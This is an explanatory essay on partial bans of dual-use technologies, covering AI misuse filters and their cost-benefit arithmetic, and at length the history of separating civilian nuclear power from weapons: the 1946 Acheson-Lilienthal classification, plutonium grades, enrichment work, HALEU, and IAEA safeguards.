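# Separating the beneficial uses of a dangerous technology from its risky ones

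## What does it mean to permit some uses of a technology and ban others?

Many useful technologies can also be used to kill large numbers of people. Uranium fuels both power stations and bombs, and some pesticides are closely related to nerve gas. Governments often respond with a partial ban, which permits some uses, forbids others, and relies on licences or inspections to keep the two apart. The main nuclear treaty lets most countries run reactors but not build weapons, and the treaty against chemical weapons lets the chemical industry keep operating. Lawmakers, companies and researchers now propose similar rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Some would allow AI for drug discovery but block it for poison design. Others would allow narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a small set of tasks, but ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual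 work.

The case for a partial ban has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The technology has valuable uses that carry little risk.
2. Lawmakers can describe those uses in a rule that marks them off from the dangerous ones.
3. Inspectors, or somebody else, can detect breaches of the rule.
4. The rule will hold, even when people stand to gain by breaking or loosening it.
5. So a partial ban is better than a total ban, which throws away the valuable uses, and better than a free market, which lets in the dangerous ones.

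Agreeing that some uses of a technology should be banned is usually easier than writing and enforcing the ban. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) accepts that some applications of AI may deserve an outright ban, but warns that such bans are difficult to enforce. It gives the example of the European Union's AI law, under which officials would struggle to decide whether a given system counts as "manipulative" or "exploitative".

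The argument also has a gap. A clear, enforceable and lasting rule can still prevent more good than harm, or leave so much danger that a total ban would have been wiser. The conclusion compares three policies, so it needs some estimate of how large the benefits and harms are.

### What "dual use" means

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Older legal usage applied the term more narrowly, to things with both civilian and military uses. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* traces the term to a 1993 text on weapons of mass destruction, which already treats the idea as familiar.

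No legal definition of "dual-use" is generally accepted. In *Definitions of concepts*, Sánchez Cobaleda compared the main treaties and export-control agreements and found the term in only two international regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, both groups of states that coordinate their export controls. The other texts contrast good uses with bad ones in different ways.

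The major weapons treaties, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, distinguish peaceful from non-peaceful purposes. "Non-peaceful" is vague, but Sánchez Cobaleda thinks the context makes its meaning mostly clear, because in a treaty about a weapon, a non-peaceful use is one meant to produce that weapon.

Export-control law more often contrasts civil with military uses. The EU's 2021 regulation covers items "which can be used for both civil and military purposes", as Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force* quotes it, and anything usable for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The military label is not a very good guide to danger, because it applies to an army vaccinating its soldiers, which is peaceful, but not to a terrorist cell with a home laboratory, whose members are civilians.

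Because of that second problem, regulators moved towards distinguishing uses by intention, benevolent or malevolent, especially after the attacks of September 11, 2001. American export rules show the shift. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, quotes the phrase "military and other strategic uses" from a 2000 version. The text in force in 2025, published by the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) as *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, also includes terrorism. Sánchez Cobaleda considers intention the closest of these criteria to the essence of dual use. She also calls it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to regulate, since a customs officer who inspects a pump can't see what its buyer intends to do with it.

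The list of forbidden uses has also grown. In 2013 the Wassenaar states added cyber-surveillance software to their control lists, and the EU's 2021 regulation controls such software because governments may use it for repression at home. Neither step has much to do with weapons of mass destruction. Deciding which uses are bad is partly political, and the decision can change while the technology stays the same.

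### Where a rule can draw the line

A rule can separate permitted from forbidden uses at five places:

- Purpose: you may carry a new kitchen knife home to cook with, but not to threaten a neighbour.
- Material and quantity: a pharmacist sells two packets of painkillers to any customer and refuses to sell fifty.
- Facility or activity: a town allows barbecues in the picnic area and forbids them in the dry woods beside it.
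- Capability: a hire company fits its vans with a device that stops them going faster than 100 km/h.
- User: a bar serves adults and turns children away.

Of the ways to separate permitted uses from banned ones, purpose is the closest to what people care about and the hardest to observe. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for the most effective ways to hack a network. An attacker and a security professional would type the same words. A limit on capability removes the need to guess the purpose because it blocks the answer for both, which is why the paper calls such limits a blunt tool. Material, quantity and location are easy to check, but they are only indirect measures of danger, and a determined person can look for a way around limits on them.

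Real regimes mix these approaches. For instance, the chemical weapons treaty combines lists of named chemicals with a general-purpose criterion, a rule that bans a substance depending on why someone holds it.

### Separability, verifiability and durability

How well a rule that permits some uses of a technology and bans others works depends on three properties. Technical separability is the degree to which the permitted activity cannot produce the banned result, whatever the operator intends. Verifiability is how well an outsider can detect that someone is using a permitted activity for a banned purpose. Political durability is how well the rule survives pressure from those who would gain by breaking it.

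A rule can be easy to verify even when the permitted and banned uses are hard to separate technically. Suppose a family keeps the mother's sleeping tablets in a locked medicine cabinet, and the rule is one tablet a night, for her only. There is almost no technical separability, because the same tablets that help her sleep are poisonous by the handful, and the lock doesn't control what the key-holder does after opening the cabinet. Verifiability is good, because anyone can count the tablets on Sunday. If the drug came as a syrup, a thief could top up the bottle with water, and verifiability would be poor even though the lock, the rule and the drug were the same.

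Whether the rule lasts is a separate question. After a few months, a grandfather who sleeps badly asks for one tablet, then for the key, and by winter the key hangs on a hook beside the cabinet. The Sunday count still shows when tablets are missing, but nobody minds any more. Perfect separability would not have kept the rule in place either. If the doctor had prescribed a remedy that was harmless in any dose but did not work, the family would have gone back to the old tablets.

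Examples of low separability are easy to find. Anderljung and Hazell describe two researchers who worked with MegaSyn, a program that proposes new drug molecules and normally penalises toxic ones. In 2021 they reversed that setting, in effect swapping a 1 and a 0. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, the program had listed more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. Making any of them would still have taken ingredients, equipment and chemical skill, but the only barrier in the software itself was the setting.

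Robert Rosner points out in his preface to Harris's volume that effective governance requires the ability to identify and punish violators. In his view, investigators can sometimes trace radioactive material to its origin, but tracing a biological attack is far harder, and tracing a cyberattack may be practically impossible.

Rosner also describes a slow threat to durability as rare capabilities become common. High-precision machining once required a major industrial effort, but by 2016 a well-funded terrorist group could afford a complete computer-controlled workshop. As it becomes cheaper to cross a line, more people can cross it. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses the same observation to object to access limits. It describes an "adaptation buffer", the limited time to prepare defences between the first frontier model with a dangerous ability and the spread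 of that ability to everyone. A limit that only provides time to prepare can still be worth having, but it does not satisfy the fourth premise.

A limit can be useful even if it is imperfect. Rosner calls it remarkable that there have been so few major violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, given how weak enforcement has been.

### Weighing the harm prevented against the good use blocked

Nearly every restriction on misuse also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and argue that we should judge a restriction by weighing the harm it prevents against the good use it blocks. They express this tradeoff as the product of two ratios.

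Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The first ratio measures how bad the misuse is compared with the good the technology does, and the second measures how precisely the restriction targets the misuse. (One sentence of the paper inverts the Targetedness Ratio, but the equation fits the argument.) Their product is the total harm prevented divided by the total value lost, so a result above 1 favours the restriction over doing nothing.

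Suppose an AI service receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. The filter stops 9 of the 10 harmful requests, but it also blocks about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 509 blocked requests are harmful.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much good or harm the blocked requests would have done, as well as how many there are. Suppose each harmless request is worth $1 to the person who makes it, and a refusal destroys all of that value. The filter then costs $500. It is worth using if the 9 misuses it blocks would have done more than $500 of damage in total, or about $56 each. The formula gives the same answer. The Targetedness Ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18, and there is roughly 1 misuse for every 1,000 uses, so the product passes 1 when the average misuse does about 56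 times as much harm as the average use does good.

The comparison changes again if a total ban is also an option. The amounts below are the value of the requests that get through minus the harm they do, so a total ban, which lets none through, is worth zero.

| Average harm of a harmful request | No filter | Filter | Total ban | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $9,790 | $9,470 | $0 | No filter |
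| $1,000 | −$10 | $8,490 | $0 | Filter |
| $1,000,000 | −$9,990,010 | −$990,510 | $0 | Total ban |

With these numbers, the partial ban is the best of the three policies only when the average harm is between about $56 and $9,490. Below that range, the filter's drawbacks outweigh the harm it prevents. Above it, the one harmful request that gets through does more harm than all the service's benefits can offset.

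The average of about $1 million in the last row could also come from nine petty frauds at $20 each and one request that leads to $10 million of damage. So the verdict can depend almost entirely on the worst harm that one user might cause, which is usually the figure that people know least about. Anderljung and Hazell reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They write that where misuse outweighs use, a restriction that drives a system's value to zero is "a blessing, not a curse", and they cite DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs. The benefits of drug-discovery software may well exceed its harms, but they argue that the possible harm is severe enough to justify spending heavily on a well-targeted restriction.

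The invented filter's error rates are also somewhat optimistic. OpenAI's 2023 classifier for detecting AI-written text, a different task, caught 26% of its targets and wrongly flagged 9% of everything else. A misuse filter with those rates would be worth using only if the average harm were at least about $346, instead of $56. The threshold also depends on what people do after being blocked. If half of the blocked wrongdoers rephrase their request and succeed, the original threshold doubles to about $111. If half of the blocked honest users also find what they need elsewhere, it falls back to $56.

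Counting requests misses some of the effects of a restriction. Restricting misuse can make a technology more valuable to everyone else. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in blocking it. Restrictions can also do harm. Academics who lose access to the most advanced models can no longer examine them for faults, and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) notes that a filter on virology, meant to stop bioterrorists, may hinder students and the scientists who fight disease.

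In the last row of the table, the filter would have to catch more than 99.9% of harmful requests to beat a total ban. The alternative is to reduce the damage from each successful misuse, the approach *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* favours. A society that can better withstand misuse can safely permit more of the technology.

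## Where is the technical line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons?

The first full attempt to sort a technology into safe and dangerous activities dates from March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The US State Department had asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group, which included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They answered to a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which they wrote, is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

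A nuclear bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier form of the element with the same chemistry. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to below 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but it forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. So both ways of getting bomb material use the kinds of plants that a civilian power industry also wants.

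*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected a system in which nations would run nuclear plants themselves, promise not to make weapons, and let inspectors check. It concluded that no inspection system could give reasonable security against a country that diverted plutonium from its own reactors, because inspectors would have to work out what the owner meant to do with it. The report instead proposed that an international agency own and run every dangerous activity, while nations and companies carried on the safe ones under licence. This would make the owner's purpose irrelevant, because if only the agency could lawfully mine uranium, anybody else's mine would be a "red light" from the day it opened.

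### The 1946 classification

The consultants called an activity safe if it physically could not contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators wanted and even with very little supervision. They called it dangerous if, as it stood or after small alterations, it solved any one of a bomb-maker's three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enough uranium-235 or plutonium, and making a weapon out of that. A uranium mine was dangerous by this test, even though its owner would still need several other plants to make a bomb.

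Quantity and quality also mattered. A plant counted as safe if it held too little material for a bomb and held it only in "denatured" form, meaning mixed with something that spoils it for weapons, provided that it did not produce large quantities of usable material itself. If the material was only scarce, or only denatured, the plant might still be safe with some supervision. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* sorts the field as follows:

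| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and research | Safe | The clearest case, with no reason for limits |
| Small research reactors with denatured fuel | Safe | Too little material, and of the wrong quality, even if someone pooled the fuel of many reactors |
| Large power reactors with denatured fuel | Safe, but marginal | Diversion would be conspicuous, and the first few weapons might take two or three years |
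| Mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Provides the raw material |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | Provides uranium-235 |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | Dangerous | Provides plutonium |
| Research on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Leads directly to weapons |

The consultants admitted that the line between the two classes "will not stay fixed". Better weapon designs might one day use denatured material. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but the consultants noted that this was "not a law of nature". They were right, since gas centrifuges, which most enrichment plants now use, need roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion plants needed for the same work. The consultants thought that an agency unable to redraw the line as the technology changed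 would not deserve confidence.

They also admitted that the safe reactors could not exist without dangerous ones, because the denatured fuel has to be made in plants that can also make bomb material. They estimated that every kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor, so the international agency would have to run about half of any large atomic power industry. Technical separability could be high for a single reactor but was low for the industry as a whole, since a country could run a safe reactor only if somebody trustworthy ran the fuel plant.

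Governments never set up the agency. By the 1950s prospectors had also found so much uranium that owning all the mines was no longer workable, as Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation*. Activities that the consultants had reserved for an international body came under national control, so keeping nuclear power separate from weapons depended more on denaturing than they had intended.

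### Denaturing

The consultants hoped to denature reactor fuel, much as manufacturers denature industrial alcohol by adding a poison so that nobody will drink it. Time magazine called their brief remarks on the subject the "heart & soul" of the plan, but secrecy rules kept the consultants from explaining how it would work.

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, then convened a group of its leading scientists to clear up the confusion. In a statement that the State Department (1946) released on April 9, they explained that denaturing means adding another isotope of the same element. Because the two isotopes have the same chemistry, ordinary chemical methods cannot separate them. Separating them requires a plant like those at Oak Ridge, but smaller. The scientists estimated that building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would take one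 to three years.

The scientists also warned against relying too heavily on denaturing. If a suitable plant already existed, the delay it caused would shrink to some months. With some materials, denaturing would make a weapon much less effective but still possible. They expected denaturing to help as part of a larger system of control, but said plainly that it could not remove the danger of atomic war by itself.

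The idea has lasted for uranium, where the added isotope is uranium-238. International practice treats uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched and unsuitable for direct use in a weapon. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from a group of independent nuclear experts, puts the enrichment of fuel for current light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor, below 5%.

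When uranium is diluted this way, some of the uranium-238 that makes the fuel unfit for a bomb turns into plutonium in the reactor. The consultants had classed power reactors as safe only if they contained no additional uranium or thorium from which to make new bomb material. An ordinary modern power reactor does not meet that condition, because its fuel is more than 95% uranium-238.

### Is plutonium from power reactors fit for weapons?

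This side effect matters mainly because plutonium from power reactors can be used in weapons. Weapon designers prefer plutonium-239, but the longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 and other undesirable isotopes build up in it. Ordinary power generation therefore makes its own plutonium less suitable for weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, lists the usual grades as weapons-grade, with less than 7% plutonium-240; fuel-grade, with 7% to just under 19%; and reactor-grade, with 19% or more.

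In 1977 the United States disclosed that it had set off a nuclear explosion in 1962 using reactor-grade plutonium. The Department of Energy's later fact sheet, *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, adds that the yield was below 20 kilotons and that the plutonium came from Britain. The department has not released the plutonium's isotopic mix.

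Critics think the test's significance has been overstated. In 1962 American officials called any plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240 "reactor-grade", because the fuel-grade category did not come into use until the 1970s. The fact sheet does not say which definition it follows. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote in 2002 that the plutonium-240 content was only 12%, citing an unnamed source. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, has given a figure that implies 13 to 14%.

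Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...*, argues that these figures are too low. In 1957 American officials asked for plutonium with 20% plutonium-240 from the Hanford reactors. The fuel kept rupturing, and Hanford eventually produced about 10 kg at 15%, so the United States would have had little reason to ask Britain for plutonium at 12 or 14%. Britain had been leaving some fuel in its reactors unusually long as an experiment, and this fuel could have supplied plutonium at 20 to 23%. J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said in 1993 that the test used plutonium with the highest plutonium-240 content available.

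Jones's case is circumstantial, but I find it more convincing than an anonymous figure that leaves the British purchase unexplained. It doesn't quite settle the matter, though. Jones accepts that the plutonium in today's spent fuel is further from weapons-grade, the equivalent of over 30% plutonium-240, and that nobody has tested a weapon made from it. He relies instead on the Department of Energy's statement that its wider test records, which outsiders can't check, and its predictive methods show that such weapons would work.

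Official policy doesn't depend on the 1962 test alone, though. The Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) concludes that both simple and advanced programmes could make weapons from all these grades. International rules require the same safeguards for every grade, exempting only plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238. Still, every state that had built plutonium weapons by 1997 had chosen weapons-grade material, and in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium. Reactor-grade plutonium is clearly harder to work with, but even if the critics are right that the 1962 test proved less than the government claimed, that doesn't show the material is harmless.

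The plutonium's grade also depends on the operator, who can get weapons-grade material by removing fuel early. This is a wasteful way to generate power, but the 1946 criterion required safety whatever the operator's intentions. Britain's Calder Hall and Chapelcross reactors supplied electricity, but their main task was to make weapons-grade plutonium. British Nuclear Fuels confirmed that the plutonium in the American test came from these reactors, according to Statewatch's *BNF plutonium used in US tests*. Shortly before, a minister had told the House of Lords that reprocessed plutonium from commercial power stations was not suitable for weapons.

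Extraction is a more useful technical line for plutonium. Plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste, and extracting it requires a chemical plant. Once it has been extracted, its isotopic makeup doesn't provide the barrier the consultants had hoped for. An article in Scientific American draws the line here, between "bomb-resistant" nuclear energy and a "bomb-prone" kind that has to extract plutonium to keep its fuel cycle going.

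A lot of plutonium is already on the weapons side of that line. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites an estimate of 316 tons of separated civilian plutonium in 2020. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg is enough for a first bomb, so the civilian stock alone would be enough for nearly 40,000 bombs. The United States turned away from extracting plutonium for civilian power in the 1970s, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to consider using surplus military plutonium as reactor fuel, as CSIS's *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI* reports. Senator Ed Markey objected that this would create proliferation risks.

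### How much work does an enrichment cap leave?

With uranium, we can calculate how far reactor fuel is from bomb material. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. An enrichment plant takes in feed and produces two streams, the enriched product and the depleted "tails". The work required is

Work = P × V(product) + W × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

where P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and

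V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is the value function and x is the share of uranium-235. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction, so the formula measures how much sorting the plant has done.

Suppose we want 1 kg of uranium at 90%, starting from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaving tails at 0.3%. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, so the plant needs (0.9 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kg of feed, and 217.25 kg leaves as tails. The values of V are 1.7578 for the product, 5.7713 for the tails and 4.8689 for the feed. So the work is

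1.7578 + 217.25 × 5.7713 − 218.25 × 4.8689 ≈ 193 units.

Now suppose the plant enriches the uranium in steps, pausing at 4%, 20% and 60%. Each later step leaves its tails at the natural level, and the operator sends them back to the start as feed, so the total is still 193 units. The step to 4% has to produce about 27 kg at 5.28 units per kilogram, which comes to 143 units, or 74% of the total.

The last column below imagines a plant that would need exactly a year to make some fixed quantity of 90% uranium from natural uranium.

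| Starting material | Needed for 1 kg at 90% | Work left | Share of work done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711% | 218 kg | 193 units | 0% | 365 days |
| 4% | 27 kg | 50 units | 74% | 94 days |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 16 units | 92% | 29 days |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 4 units | 98% | 8 days |

Uranium enriched to 4% is almost three-quarters of the way to 90%. Counting atoms helps show why. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, you have to remove about 825 of the others to reach 4%, another 140 to reach 20%, and only about 27 more to reach 90%.

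A cap on enrichment therefore delays a would-be bomb-maker, and a lower cap causes a longer delay. The cap isn't a physical barrier, because centrifuges that enrich uranium to 4% can also enrich it to 90%. The times in the table assume that the operator has enough starting material and can rearrange the plant without delay, so a real attempt could take longer, but a plant with ten times the capacity would need only a tenth of the time.

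Civilian enrichment plants are large by military standards. A big power reactor uses very roughly 20 tonnes of fresh fuel a year. Enriching that fuel to 4% takes about 105,000 units of work, enough to make nearly 550 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium. The IAEA's accounting threshold for one weapon is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, so a plant that can supply a single power reactor could in principle supply about 20 bombs a year, and a cap on enrichment level does not reduce that capacity.

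### Replacing highly enriched uranium

Dilution has worked much better for research reactors and medical isotopes. Many research reactors built in the 1960s and 1970s ran on uranium enriched to about 90%, often on university campuses with modest security. A thief who stole enough fresh fuel would not have needed an enrichment plant. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert these reactors to uranium enriched to just below 20%.

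Conversion was difficult because a reactor core needs a certain amount of uranium-235 in a limited space. Fuel enriched to 20% contains about four and a half times as much total uranium as fuel enriched to 90% with the same uranium-235 content, so engineers had to develop denser fuels that would fit into the existing cores. By the early 2020s more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants had either converted or closed. That figure somewhat overstates the success of conversion, since a closed reactor isn't evidence that low-enriched fuel is adequate. Some of the most powerful research reactors, including five in the United States, still had no suitable fuel.

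Medical isotopes are an even clearer success. Hospitals use technetium-99m in tens of millions of scans a year, and it comes from molybdenum-99, which producers make by irradiating small pieces of uranium. For decades most used highly enriched uranium. Switching to low-enriched uranium meant handling more uranium and more waste for the same output, and getting regulators to approve the new process. Australia, South Africa and the Netherlands had all switched by 2018. In January 2022 the United States ended exports of highly enriched uranium for this purpose, and by 2023 the last large supplier to the world market, in Belgium, had switched.

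This worked because researchers wanted neutrons and hospitals wanted molybdenum-99, and neither needed high enrichment for its own sake. The isotope works the same in a scan whichever uranium it was made from. The change removes bomb material from places where thieves might reach it, and from countries that have no enrichment plant. It offers less protection against a country that has one, as the table above shows.

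### Is 20% still the right line?

Some companies now want to use much larger quantities of uranium enriched to just under the 20% line. Many designs for small power reactors depend on high-assay low-enriched uranium, or HALEU, which contains between 10 and 20% uranium-235. In June 2024 Scott Kemp and four colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that HALEU could be used directly in weapons, contrary to a common assumption. They suggested an enrichment ceiling of 10 to 12%. *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel* (2024) summarises the article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, one of whose physicists co-wrote it.

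That ceiling would increase the enrichment time only modestly. In the example above, a plant starting at 10 to 12% would need 44 to 51 days instead of 29. The stronger reason for the ceiling is that someone with enough material at 20% might skip further enrichment altogether. A research reactor may hold only a few kilograms of such fuel, but a fleet of power reactors would need tonnes. The 1946 criterion already allowed for this, since a plant counted as safe without special supervision only if its material was both denatured and scarce.

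The claim is contested. The American Nuclear Society (2024), which represents more than 10,000 nuclear professionals, objected to the article in an open letter to *Science*. Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear security agency, replied in January 2025 that her agency was finalising plans for a National Academies study of the risks. She said that the type of reactor and the quantity and form of the fuel were important factors alongside enrichment, according to IPFM. The US government has meanwhile continued to allocate the fuel, with a third round of conditional allocations in July 2026 for a NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026).

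## Did permitting civilian nuclear energy spread the bomb?

The consultants of 1946 thought that inspectors could never make nationally owned nuclear plants safe, but governments adopted national ownership with inspections anyway. Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons since then than many people feared. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and in 2026 only nine do. But India got the plutonium for its first explosion from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and Iran enriched uranium almost to weapons grade in a programme it calls civilian.

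### From international ownership to national programmes

Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a version of the consultants' plan to the United Nations in June 1946. His version added penalties for violators, which no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. Whichever side moved first would have had to trust the other. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

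By the end of 1952 the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs, so secrecy had failed too. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a plan for governments to deposit uranium with a new international agency, which would share it out for medicine, farming and electricity. The agency opened in 1957 as the IAEA, but it never collected or distributed much uranium. Instead, the United States and other suppliers sent reactors, fuel and training directly to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully.

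In 1954, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned his American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, that reactors would spread the material for bombs around the world.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned these promises into a general bargain. The five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, but had to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other country that joined gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A country can leave the treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

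### Does the right to nuclear energy include enrichment?

Article IV covers "research, production and use" of nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment. Iran and many developing countries argue that enrichment is part of producing nuclear energy, and that a right to reactors means little if foreign suppliers can cut off the fuel. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium without having nuclear weapons, so a ban that applied only to newcomers would also discriminate, which Article IV forbids.

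American governments have usually replied that the treaty creates no specific right to enrich uranium. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel, as many do, and the treaty's right to peaceful nuclear energy applies only if the country keeps its promise not to seek weapons.

The treaty does not forbid enrichment under inspection, but it also does not oblige a supplier to sell the technology to a particular buyer. Suppliers can therefore demand that a customer give up enrichment, and the customer can look for another supplier. This leaves the most important technical line in the fuel cycle, between countries that enrich and those that don't, to commercial and diplomatic bargaining.

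### How inspectors check for diversion

Most countries in the treaty accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material. These work in four steps:

1. Declaration: the government lists its nuclear material and gives the IAEA the design of each plant. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings.
2. Accounting: operators record everything that enters or leaves, and usually measure their whole stock once a year.
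3. Inspection: inspectors count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take samples and compare the results with the books. Cameras and seals show whether anyone moved material between visits.
4. Evaluation: the agency investigates discrepancies. If it can't resolve them, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

The agency aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly enough material to make a first bomb, allowing for waste. It also sets a deadline for detection, which is shorter for material closer to being usable in a weapon.

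| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The one-month goal is not especially strict. The IAEA estimates that turning pure plutonium or highly enriched uranium compounds into weapon parts takes one to three weeks, so a well-prepared country might finish before an inspector noticed.

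Accounting works best at ordinary reactors, where the fuel comes in large, numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder in plants that handle powders, liquids or gases. The agency calculates

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The gap between the nuclear material a plant should have and the amount it measures would be zero if measurements were perfect and no material was diverted or accidentally lost. In practice, measurement errors produce a gap even if nobody steals anything.

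Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to extract plutonium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If about 1% of the fuel is plutonium, a plant running at that capacity processes 8,000 kg of it a year. A measurement error of 1%, the IAEA's usual standard for such plants, is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. To keep the chance of a false alarm to no more than 5%, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645 × 80 ≈ 132 kg. The missing amount must be about twice that, 263 kg, to have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm, and that is enough for more than 30 bombs. On the same assumptions, monthly accounting would reduce the figure for a sudden theft to about 22 kg, but a gradual theft could still go undetected within the yearly error. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

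Iraq exposed a more basic weakness in inspections of declared nuclear material, which could miss secret work elsewhere. Inspectors regularly visited this material in Iraq in the 1980s, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings, some on the same site. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also began a rushed project to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its inspected research reactors. The Gulf War interrupted the project, and inspectors learned how large the secret programme had been only after the war.

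The nuclear programmes of Iraq and North Korea led the IAEA to finalise the Additional Protocol in 1997 (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*). Countries that adopt it must also report uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice or less, and take environmental samples that may reveal tiny traces of enriched uranium. The original system mainly checked whether a country's declaration was correct, while the protocol does much more to check whether it is complete. But adopting the protocol is voluntary, and a country can still refuse to let inspectors in.

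### India and the "peaceful" explosion

India had no obligation to accept inspections at CIRUS, the research reactor where it made plutonium, so it had no inspectors to deceive there. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply the reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run on natural uranium. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. It then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the spent fuel, using a method that the United States had declassified in the 1950s.

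CIRUS could make up to about 10 kg of plutonium a year, a little more than one significant quantity. On 18 May 1974 India used some of this plutonium in an underground explosion in the Rajasthan desert. The Indian government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said India had broken no promise. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept this interpretation, and it ended nuclear cooperation in 1976. India had never joined the NPT, so the explosion did not violate the treaty.

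Peaceful nuclear explosions were respectable when India made its argument, though it now looks like a transparent excuse. The United States carried out 27 nuclear tests between 1961 and 1973 under a programme to develop civilian uses, such as digging canals and releasing natural gas. One in Nevada in 1962 left a crater about 390 metres wide. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 peaceful explosions, some to put out fires at gas wells. Under Article V of the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons were to share the benefits, but the nuclear powers would supply the explosions, since a country that built its own device would also have built a bomb.

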